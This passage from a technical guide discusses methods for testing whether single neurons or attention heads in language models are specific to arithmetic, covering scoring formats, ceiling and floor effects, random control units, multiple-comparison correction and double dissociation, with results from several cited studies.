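| MMLU | Which of four answers to an exam question is right | It tests knowledge more than language, and some of its subjects are mathematical |

A BLiMP item might contrast "The keys on the cabinet are old" with "The keys on the cabinet is old". As *TokEval* (2026) describes, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence, and the model is right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. These totals are not adjusted for length, so a sentence that splits into more tokens is at a disadvantage. An ablation leaves the token counts unchanged but can alter how much each extra token lowers the total. It is therefore best to use pairs with equal token counts, and to report the average gap between the totals as well as the share of correct choices.

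Perplexity and grammar pairs measure language more directly than the two benchmarks do. MMLU is still useful for checking whether an ablation has destroyed the model's knowledge, but the researcher should leave out its mathematics questions or report them separately. Otherwise, damage to arithmetic will also lower the language score and make the difference between arithmetic and language damage look smaller than it is.

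### Written answers against multiple choice

Many studies score arithmetic on answers that the model writes and language on multiple choice. This can produce a convincing but false selective drop, as the results of He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, demonstrate. They removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

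| Test | Intact model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (written answers) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (written answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The score on NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions with no calculation, also collapsed when the eight MLP layers were removed, so the first two rows alone don't show that those layers were devoted to mathematics. Removing attention layers did less damage. GSM8K lost 12.2 points and NQ-Open 7.0, about 25% of the original score in each case, while MMLU hardly changed. The proportional loss on mathematics was therefore no greater than the loss on other questions with written answers.

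Writing an answer is more fragile than picking one from four options because the correct token has to beat the whole vocabulary instead of three alternatives, and a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. To isolate this effect, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked the same questions both ways. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and looked at questions the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. The pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In such cases the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5, so usually only a few tokens ranked above it.

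Wen and colleagues also expressed each drop as a share of the accuracy that the format could lose. On this scale, written answers fell by 0.21 and multiple choice by 0.05, but smaller Qwen models lost at least as much on multiple choice as on written answers. Both studies removed far more than one unit, so the confound may be much smaller in a math-neuron test, but a researcher would need to check this.

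There is also no standard correction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching between written answers and log-likelihood scoring changed the score by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap came from a prompt template that did not suit the token position being scored. An ablation report should therefore include the exact template, the worked examples and their order, and the position of the scored token.

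The simplest solution is to score arithmetic and general language in the same way. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes three versions of a benchmark that make this possible: the model writes an answer, chooses among several, or receives the correct answer so that the researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to it. Shrestha and colleagues used the probability method to check whether removing single layers had damaged calculation itself or only the writing of long solutions. They gave the model 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct digit, so the removal had damaged calculation itself.

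They also compared GSM8K with news summarisation, both of which require written answers. Removing certain single layers sharply lowered GSM8K scores but left summarisation scores largely stable. This is better evidence of a selective drop than a comparison with the multiple-choice MMLU, but it is still imperfect because summaries usually get partial credit, while a final number is marked right or wrong.

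### Near 0% and near 100%

Ablating a unit changes accuracy only if it changes the model's top answer. Suppose the intact model gives 158 a probability of 98% after "226 - 68 =", and ablating a unit lowers this to 60%. The answer is still correct, so accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.49 nats. On a harder sum, the probability of the right answer might fall from 2% to 0.2%. Accuracy again stays the same, because the model was already wrong, but the log-probability falls by 2.3 nats. Huang found both extremes of accuracy in GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0% on sums and 99.5% on a copying task.

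These limits can make equal damage look selective. An item's margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Suppose an ablation lowers every margin by 1, on both sums and grammar items. Accuracy then falls by the share of items whose margin was between 0 and 1. If that share was 30% for sums and 1% for grammar items, $\Delta$ is 29 percentage points.

Log-probability can reveal changes that accuracy misses, but it too becomes less sensitive as the model approaches certainty. With only two plausible answers, reducing the margin by 1 lowers log-probability by about 0.01 nats if the margin starts at 5, but by 0.5 nats if it starts at 0.5. It is therefore worth reporting the average margin alongside log-probability and accuracy, and choosing sums and language items that are about equally hard for the intact model.

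If an answer has several tokens, the researcher can add up their log-probabilities, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time so that an early mistake doesn't affect the scores of later tokens. But longer answers have more terms to add, so a comparison between digits and number words should also give the average per token.

### How perplexity hides damage to numbers

Log-probability can still conceal damage when it is averaged over ordinary text, which contains few numbers. Suppose that 2% of the tokens are numerals, and that ablating a unit raises the loss on each of them by 1.5 nats while leaving all other tokens unchanged. The average loss rises by

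$$\Delta L = 0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.03 \text{ nats}.$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so if it started at 8.00 it becomes

$$8.00 \times e^{0.03} \approx 8.24.$$

The rise is only 3%, even though the probability of the correct numeral has typically fallen to 22% of what it was. Suppose that ablating the same unit also raises the loss on the answers to bare sums by 1.5 nats. Ablation then harms those answers only as much as it harms the year in "The First World War began in 1914", which requires no calculation. The unit helps the model to produce numbers in general, but comparing 1.5 with 0.03 makes the damage to arithmetic look 50 times greater than the damage to language.

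The same dilution occurs in real data. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, compared ways of predicting numbers in hospital records, where numerals made up 4.3% of the tokens. Switching methods cut perplexity on numerals from 495.95 to 263.22 (after an adjustment for numbers and words outside the vocabulary). Perplexity on words barely changed, from 4.96 to 4.95, and the total fell only from 6.05 to 5.88.

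An ablation study should therefore report the change in loss separately for numerals and for all other tokens. If the loss rises as much on ordinary numerals as on the answers to sums, the unit is not specific to calculation. The case for a math neuron is stronger if the loss rises only on the answers. Separate figures also show when the damage is not specific to numbers, as when the loss on every token rises by 0.03 nats and total perplexity again goes from 8.00 to 8.24.

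### A model set of control tasks

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed a set of tasks that separates many of these skills. Four of them are especially useful here:

- **Calculating an expression:** given 2 * 1 + 3, the model should answer 5.
- **Spelling it out:** given the same expression, the model should write "two times one plus three". It has to read the numbers and symbols but not calculate.
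- **Parsing an expression:** given 6 + 2 * 5, the model should identify 2 * 5 as the part to calculate first.
- **Parsing a sentence:** given "many students study", the model should find the main word of the most deeply nested phrase, which is "students".

The other tasks in the full set of ten include sums written in number words, word problems from GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, and three tests of grammar and word meaning. The researchers used 500 pairs of prompts for each task and tested five models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

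For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that supports the task. They started from a clean prompt and a corrupted one with a different answer, such as "2 * 12 + 3" and "13 - 4 + 9". Using gradients, they estimated how much each connection contributes to the model's preference for the clean answer, and they kept the top 2.5%. They then tested each circuit on every task. The connections in the circuit kept their values from the clean prompt, and all the others received their values from the corrupted one. If $m$ is the preference for the clean answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

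$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit fully restores the model's normal preference, and 0 means it restores nothing. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with subject-verb agreement as an example of a grammar test:

| Circuit found on | Calculating | Spelling out | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | Agreement |
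|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | -0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | -0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | -0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

On sums written in words, the calculation circuit scored 0.53, almost as well as the circuit found on that task, which scored 0.57. It did little for language, scoring at most 0.25 on each of the four language tasks in all five models. Circuits for different tasks shared few connections, except for closely related pairs such as sums in digits and sums in words.

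Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. Their results support this, but the separation is weaker when language circuits are tested on calculation than when the calculation circuit is tested on language. In Qwen3-8B, the four language circuits scored 0.20–0.29 on calculation, a third to a half of the calculation circuit's score. In Qwen3-1.7B, the sentence-parsing circuit scored 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the calculation circuit. A comparison with random circuits of the same size would make these scores easier to interpret.

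The spelling-out circuit came closer still, with 0.48 on calculation in Qwen3-8B. The researchers suspect that spelling needs fewer than 2.5% of all connections and that the circuit therefore includes some unrelated ones. The overlap shrank when they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. They also scored only the first token of each answer, so in the expression-parsing task the model needed only the "2" of "2 * 5". When they scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse on this task, which widened the gap between parsing expressions and language.

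The same tasks would suit an ablation of a single unit. If the unit is dedicated to calculation, ablating it should harm sums in digits and in words but leave spelling out and both kinds of parsing nearly unchanged. If spelling out gets worse too, the unit probably helps to read or write numbers. Log-probabilities or margins are better measures than accuracy here, because Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both score 100% on spelling out, so accuracy could hide the damage. The study's circuits connect whole heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't show whether single neurons are divided among the tasks in the same way.

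### Where word problems belong

The same team grouped the tasks differently in an earlier study, *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025). They trained a linear classifier to distinguish language from arithmetic using the vector at the last token. The language examples were ordinary texts in five languages and questions such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?", which have a numerical answer but need no calculation. The arithmetic examples were equations in digits and in words. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier classified 100% of unseen examples correctly at every layer after the embedding. It classified GSM8K word problems as language at every layer.

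A classifier can separate two sets of prompts perfectly using any consistent difference between them, which the model may not use when it works out an answer. Classifiers of the same kind also distinguished equations in digits from equations in words with 100% accuracy, and they distinguished ordinary texts from questions about numbers. Kisako and colleagues themselves called for causal tests.

In their 2026 experiments, word problems were closer to arithmetic than to general language. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for word problems scored 0.60 on calculation, the same as the calculation circuit, but at most 0.15 on the language tasks. This fits the earlier finding that sums, code and word problems share some late MLP neurons. However, the model solved only 36.8% of the word problems, and the clean and corrupted versions of each problem differed only in their numbers. Connections that process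 the story have similar values in both versions, so this method tends to leave them out of the circuit.

The two results are compatible. A classifier labels a word problem as language because most of the text is a story, but the model still needs its arithmetic components to produce the answer.

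## How to choose candidates and test them against controls

Llama-3-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a researcher looking for a math neuron has to choose which to test. In a search this large, ablating some neurons will appear to damage arithmetic selectively by chance, even with correct hooks and fair tests. Ablating others will do so only because ablating almost any unit in the same layer would. A candidate therefore has to pass a test on new data and a comparison with similar units.

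### Ways to find a candidate

The method that takes the least compute is to compare activations on mathematical and other text. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a version from brain imaging. To find units that respond to language, they gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded every hidden dimension after every layer (131,072 values in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). They kept the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. To find units for mathematical reasoning, they compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems. MathNeuro makes a similar comparison for individual weights.

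Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, also examined the neurons' outputs. They took the neurons in Llama2-7B that were most active on word problems and listed the vocabulary entries that each neuron's output vector promotes. They then asked GPT-4 whether each list expressed a concept such as addition. This produced 113 "reasoning neurons", but 65 promoted connecting words such as "therefore", and only two promoted words related to subtraction.

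Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. The gradient measures how fast the arithmetic score $S_A$ changes when neuron $n$'s activation $h_n$ changes slightly. The drop from replacing $h_n$ with a constant $c$ is then roughly

$$D_A(n) \approx (h_n - c)\,\frac{\partial S_A}{\partial h_n}.$$

One forward and one backward pass per prompt give this estimate for every neuron at once. However, the formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from $h_n$ to $c$, which is often false. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used a refinement that averages the gradient over several points, and another method that replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*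 (Mishra, 2026) compared gradient estimates for single neurons with real ablations and found a rank correlation of 0.65. Gradients can shorten the list of candidates, but the researcher still has to ablate the neurons on it.

Ablating every unit avoids the approximation but takes much more computation. With 200 sums and 458,752 neurons, it takes about 92 million runs of the model. Compressed sensing, which ablates random groups of units and works out the individual effects from the results, needs far fewer runs. Attention heads are much easier to test because there are so few of them. Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and the main GPT-2 experiment ran in under four minutes on a computer without a GPU.

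These methods work best in combination. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) looked for a neuron that influences which number Qwen3-4B gives when asked to choose one from a range. They used a gradient score and a second, simpler score to pick 20 candidates from the last quarter of the layers, then used ablation to identify neuron 8,172 in layer 29. It ranked first on the gradient score but only 31st on the other, so they would have missed it using the simpler score alone. On newly worded requests for a number between 1 and 40, zeroing this neuron raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. This shows that a single neuron can have a large and repeatable effect, at least on an arbitrary choice. The same search found no neuron that met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B.

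The tokens used for scoring also affect the search. When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer usually appears there first, so repeating it is very easy. Mishra found that the loss on the final answer was then close to zero and gave little information for ranking attention heads. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing the heads ranked lowest by their effect on the final answer left GSM8K accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than removing those ranked lowest by their effect on the reasoning. Searches on bare sums avoid this problem because the model answers immediately.

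### Why strong activation is not enough

A neuron can be highly active on every sum and still contribute nothing to the answer. Its direct effect on the margin between the right answer and a competitor depends on its output vector $v_n$ as well as its activation. Ignoring the final rescaling, removing the neuron lowers the margin by

$$(h_n - c)\; v_n \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}),$$

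where the $w$ vectors are the rows of the unembedding for the two answers. With $c = 0$, a neuron whose activation is 10 and whose output vector has a product of 0.01 with that difference contributes 0.1 to the margin. A neuron with an activation of 1 and a product of 0.5 contributes 0.5. Comparing activations would rank these two neurons in the wrong order. The formula also leaves out any effects through later layers.

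Evidence is mixed on whether selective units matter more than others. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that they did not. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective ones significantly reduced it. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used single-neuron studies as an example of overreliance on intuition, and argued that researchers should turn such intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment can refute.

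Xu (2026) found a clear example in language models, reported in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. The models had to supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. In Pythia 1B, some late attention heads attend strongly to that name, but ablating the five most selective ones raised accuracy by 7 points. Ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points. Xu suggests that the late heads read an answer that earlier layers have computed. In OLMoE, which has a similar number of active parameters, ablating the five heads most selective for the right name did lower accuracy, by 18 points.

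Activation comparisons also depend on the text chosen for contrast. If the mathematical prompts contain digits and the other text is prose, the highest-ranking units may only detect digits. A better contrast for sums is other text full of numbers, such as dates, prices and the spelling-out prompts from Kisako and colleagues' study.

### How many neurons pass by luck

Suppose a researcher tests every neuron and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001. A neuron with no real effect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so the expected number of false candidates is

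$$458{,}752 \times 0.001 \approx 459.$$

This would be the expected result even if the model had no math neurons. Brain researchers demonstrated the same problem in 2009 by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Because they tested many small regions of the scan without correcting for the number of tests, some appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with a language model that has random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether film reviews were positive, although a standard correction should remove such weak results.

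The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests and suits a claim about a single neuron. A neuron must have a p-value below $0.05 / 458{,}752$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, which keeps the chance of any false candidate below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and suits a search for a set of neurons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/458{,}752$, and accepts the first $k$ neurons. This keeps the expected share of false candidates among the accepted neurons to about 5%.

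A small test set makes it even harder to tell real effects from luck. On 200 sums with 80% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. Suppose that accuracy is 80% before ablation and 76% after it. If the two scores came from different sums, the difference between them would have a standard error of 4.1 points, and a drop of 4 would mean little. But both scores come from the same 200 sums, so the researcher can compare them item by item. If the model loses $l$ correct answers and gains $g$ new ones out of $n$ items, the drop is $(l-g)/n$, with a standard error of about

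$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(l+g) - \frac{(l-g)^2}{n}}.$$

If ablating a unit makes the model lose 9 correct answers and gain 1 on a test of 200 sums, accuracy drops by 4 points with a standard error of 1.6 points, which is fairly good evidence of damage. If the model loses 30 and gains 22, the drop is the same but the standard error is 3.6 points. It is therefore worth saving the result for each sum, not just the total score. Log-probabilities are also worth saving for each sum, so that the researcher can calculate the change on each one and average the changes.

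A drop in accuracy that would be good evidence about a neuron chosen in advance can be worthless if the neuron was found by a search. If ablating any neuron changed ten of the 200 answers, and each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the chance that all ten were losses would be 1 in 1,024. About 448 neurons would then show a drop of 5 points by chance. They would rank highest, but their average drop on new sums would be zero.

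The researcher should choose candidates on one set of sums and test them on another, fixing the replacement value, the tokens to ablate and the scoring before looking at the second set. The correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only the tests on the second set. The significance threshold can stay at 0.05 for one candidate and becomes 0.0025 for 20. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, fixed its candidates on a discovery set and based its main results on held-out errors. Changing the candidates after seeing those results would have made the held-out set part of the search.

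Splitting the data also lets you check whether the ranking is reproducible. Huang ranked GPT-2's heads on each half of the data, and the two rankings correlated at 0.974. For single MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Mishra found a correlation of only 0.059. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of the change that rounding alone could cause. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, with a correlation of 0.781.

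The effects of removing single neurons also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. In 45 of 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group raised the loss, although the individual effects summed to a decrease. Mishra concludes that researchers should not attribute importance to single neurons at all. That may be too strong, because the correlation covers all the neurons and a few exceptional ones could still stand out. Those few would need to have much larger effects than the typical neuron on both halves of the data.

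### What to compare the candidate with

A drop on held-out sums shows that the effect is real, but not that it is unusual. For that, the researcher has to ablate other units in the same way. Different controls address different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random units from the whole model | Removing any unit does this much damage |
| Random units from the same layer | This layer is easily damaged |
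| Units with similar activation size | Any change of this size does the damage |
| Units chosen for another task | The unit matters to every task |

Fully random units are the weakest control, since many neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt and disabling them changes little. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports disabling 5,228 neurons that seemed to be related to grammar, 1.1% of those in the model. This changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The result shows that the chosen neurons were not typical, but if they were also more active than the random ones, part of the difference may come from the larger change to the model's activations.

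To control for size, the researcher needs to know how far each ablation moves the residual stream. For an MLP neuron, this distance is $|h_n - c|\,\lVert v_n\rVert$, the change in its activation times the length of its output vector. Huang and Liu compared their neuron with 100 others whose output vectors were equally long. None raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003, but they point out that this comparison matches only the weights. If a neuron has a long output vector but an activation near zero, removing it changes almost nothing. In a separate experiment, they added fixed amounts to the activations and matched the size of the change, but used only one control neuron. The average effect on the original prompts was 0.636 nats for their neuron and 0.060 for the control.

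*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind on neurons that seemed to serve one language. As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of other neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This did only about 1% as much damage as shifting the candidate neurons, and it harmed the target language and other languages equally.

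Control neurons should match the candidate's activation size on sums and on prose separately, because zeroing a neuron that is active only on sums can hardly damage prose, whatever its output weights are. If controls with the same pattern of activity produce an equally large selective drop in arithmetic, the candidate is not unusual.

For hidden dimensions, a researcher can ablate all 4,096 one by one and compare the candidate with every other. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating hidden states chosen for their role in syntax lowered grammar scores by almost the same amount as ablating random ones. When the researchers ablated attention and MLP neurons instead, the chosen neurons lowered scores by about 3% and random ones by less than 1%.

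It also matters how many controls the researcher draws. If $k$ out of $B$ control draws do at least as much damage as the candidate, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With three controls, the p-value can never be lower than 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Xu's results show how a single random draw can mislead. In OLMo 1B, ablating five chosen heads lowered accuracy on the name task by 32 points, while ablating one random set from the same layers raised it by 5, which made the advantage of the chosen heads look infinite. Over ten random sets, the average was a drop of 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the chosen heads still stood out, but by much less. In a different task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, ablating the chosen heads in Pythia 1B caused a drop of 38 points. Random sets from the same layers caused an average drop of 21.0 points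 with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the effect of the chosen heads was well within the normal range for random sets.

### A worked example with 1,000 controls

Huang's study of GPT-2 small combines most of these safeguards. Its target task was copying and its control was arithmetic, the reverse of a math-neuron test. Each copying prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. The arithmetic prompts were addition problems using numbers from 1 to 20.

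Huang first ran the whole search twice, once with the correct hook and once with the misplaced one from the existing code. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. A researcher using the misplaced hook would therefore have tested the wrong five heads.

With the correct hook, Huang chose the five heads that did the most damage on 100 copying prompts, and then measured the damage on another 100. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the candidates. The layer-matched sets excluded the candidates themselves. These are the average drops in log-probability per head, in nats:

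| Measure | Five chosen heads | Control average | Middle 90% of controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on copying, against random heads | 0.412 | 0.029 | -0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Drop on copying, against heads from the same layers | 0.412 | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Drop on copying minus drop on arithmetic, against random heads | 0.139 | 0.011 | -0.130 to 0.163 | 0.078 |

Ablating the chosen heads damaged copying more than ablating any of the 2,000 control sets. It also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.273 nats, two thirds of the drop on copying. The difference between the two drops was at least as large for 77 of the 1,000 random sets. Huang called this suggestive and ran a larger test, with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The damage to copying again exceeded both controls (p = 0.001), but the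 difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. The heads therefore affected copying, but there was no reliable evidence that the effect was specific to copying.

The result was different in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model. The difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats, and none of the 1,000 random sets matched it. Neither model could do the sums, so arithmetic was a weak control task in both. Huang also compared the difference between tasks only with heads from the whole model, even though four of GPT-2's five chosen heads were in the first two layers. A math-neuron study should also calculate $\Delta$ for layer-matched controls.

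### Random units that did serious damage

An ablation result can be misleading without enough controls. Mishra ablated the attention head that seemed most important in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. That drop alone doesn't establish that it is a "math head", because ablating a randomly chosen head can also do a lot of damage. When Mishra ablated three random heads from early layers, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for one, rose by 1.8 for another, and fell by 45.4 for the third. Mishra drew no conclusion and recommended comparing the head with 10 to 20 random ones from each range of layers. It was also unclear whether the model had lost its ability to reason or just its ability to write a readable answer.

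Rai and Yao tested their 113 reasoning neurons by adding random noise to the neurons' output vectors. Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. When they added noise to 113 random neurons instead, accuracy fell to 11.37%, a drop 44% as large. Rai and Yao took the difference as evidence that the chosen neurons are necessary for reasoning. But each neuron multiplies its output vector, including the noise, by its activation. Activations on the main prompt averaged 2.51 for the reasoning neurons and 1.15 for random ones, so the noise from the reasoning neurons entered the residual stream about twice as strongly. Adding noise to control neurons with similar activations might have reduced accuracy more.

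Rai and Yao's attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama3-8B failed because adding a little noise to just 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%. They suspected that the noise had pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. Since noise in random neurons did this much damage, the experiment could not have shown that any group of neurons was special.

### Putting two scores on the same scale

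Percentage points are not comparable between a test with written answers and a multiple-choice test. Random guessing scores almost 0% on open-ended sums but 25% on questions with four options. A simple correction expresses the drop as a share of what the intact model scored above chance:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{S(M) - S(M_u)}{S(M) - S_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Suppose that ablating a unit lowers accuracy on open-ended sums from 90% to 60%, and on four-choice language questions from 70% to 65%. The model has lost

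$$\frac{90-60}{90-0} \approx 33\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{70-65}{70-25} \approx 11\%$$

of its ability on the two tests. The raw drops differ by a factor of six, but the corrected ones differ by a factor of three.

The correction becomes unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance. If it gets 30% on four-choice questions, it is only 5 points above chance, and with 200 questions the standard error of the score is 3.2 points. The assumed chance level of 25% can also be wrong. A badly damaged model may choose option A every time, and if A is correct for 30% of the questions, it will score 30% without using the content of the questions. Shuffling the options prevents this.

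### Double dissociation and fragile tasks

Even on a common scale, one task may be more fragile than the other. If an ablation reduces the reliability of every step, in any task, from 99% to 90%, accuracy on a one-step question also falls from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on an eight-step word problem falls from $0.99^8 \approx 92\%$ to $0.90^8 \approx 43\%$. The model loses 9% of its original accuracy on the first task and 53% on the second, although the ablation damaged every step equally.

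In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report a difference that could have arisen in this way. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and several further-trained versions of each. Removing any one of the most critical layers lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks by 60–80%, while no removal lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by more than 10–30%. They concluded that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers. But the mathematics problems required long written solutions, in which one slip can ruin the answer. TriviaQA answers are short, and the researchers marked them correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the reply.

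Other details of the study support their interpretation. The largest drops in mathematics occurred at layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, with no corresponding dips in TriviaQA scores. General fragility would instead make mathematics more sensitive to the loss of any important layer. The Llama layers are also at roughly the depths where other studies found that the numbers reach the last token and the calculation begins. Without layer 15, the model still wrote fluently but worked out 20/8 as 4. The evidence therefore favors some specialisation at the level of a whole layer, not a single neuron.

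Neuropsychologists deal with fragile tasks by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing B does the reverse. Consider these invented results:

| Ablated unit | Sums | Language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| A | 40% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

Ablating A alone might only show that arithmetic is easily disrupted. Comparing the result with ablating B rules this out, because the model without A is worse at arithmetic and the model without B is worse at language. If both ablations damaged the same general resource, the model with more damage would do at least as badly as the other on both tasks.

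Removing C may do more of the same general damage as removing A, since the model without C does worse on both tasks. The pair also looks like a double dissociation because removing A hurts arithmetic more than language, while removing C hurts language more than arithmetic. General damage can produce this pattern if language scores hold up under light damage and collapse under heavy damage. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. To exclude it, the researcher should compare the two damaged models on each task, rather than the two tasks within each model. The researcher should also run held-out tests on both units, since a search through thousands of units can produce an apparent double dissociation by luck.

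AlKhamissi and colleagues could not find this pattern for language and other abilities. Ablating the top 1% of language units ruined the models' output. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", while ablating random units left the usual ending intact. But a model that cannot understand sentences fails every task posed in words, so the ablation could not spare mathematics, whereas patients with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate. Ablating the units chosen with arithmetic problems showed the expected pattern in only three of ten models, where it caused larger losses on harder mathematics questions than random ablation did. The random units came from anywhere else in the model, so differences in layer or activation size may also have contributed to the language result.

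Han and colleagues did find the pattern for language and formal reasoning, in larger models. This is probably partly because they ablated MLP neurons, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated hidden dimensions, which combine the output of many components. Problems such as "226 - 68 =" would give a fairer test of whether a model can still calculate without its language units, because they contain no sentence to understand.

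Li and Subramani extended the comparison to six tasks, including addition, in five models. For each task, they measured how much more damage it did to remove the task's own units than to remove the units chosen for the other five. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, even though removing these parts usually did more damage than removing random heads and blocks. Doing more damage than random controls is therefore not enough to show that a unit is specific to a task. Addition was an exception. Removing the heads and blocks that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. With MLP neurons, the difference across the six tasks was 29.4 points.

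## Units whose removal damages everything, arithmetic included

If ablating a unit breaks the whole model, a researcher who measures mainly arithmetic may mistake the unit for a math neuron. Searching for math neurons makes this mistake more likely, because ranking units by how much their removal damages arithmetic puts units whose removal damages everything near the top.

### A handful of neurons that can break a model

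Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. They searched in two steps:

1. They gave the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average.
2. They set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

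All 21 models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, had a set of neurons whose removal caused broad damage. In six models it contained only three neurons. Zeroing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, where zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.40 to 101.

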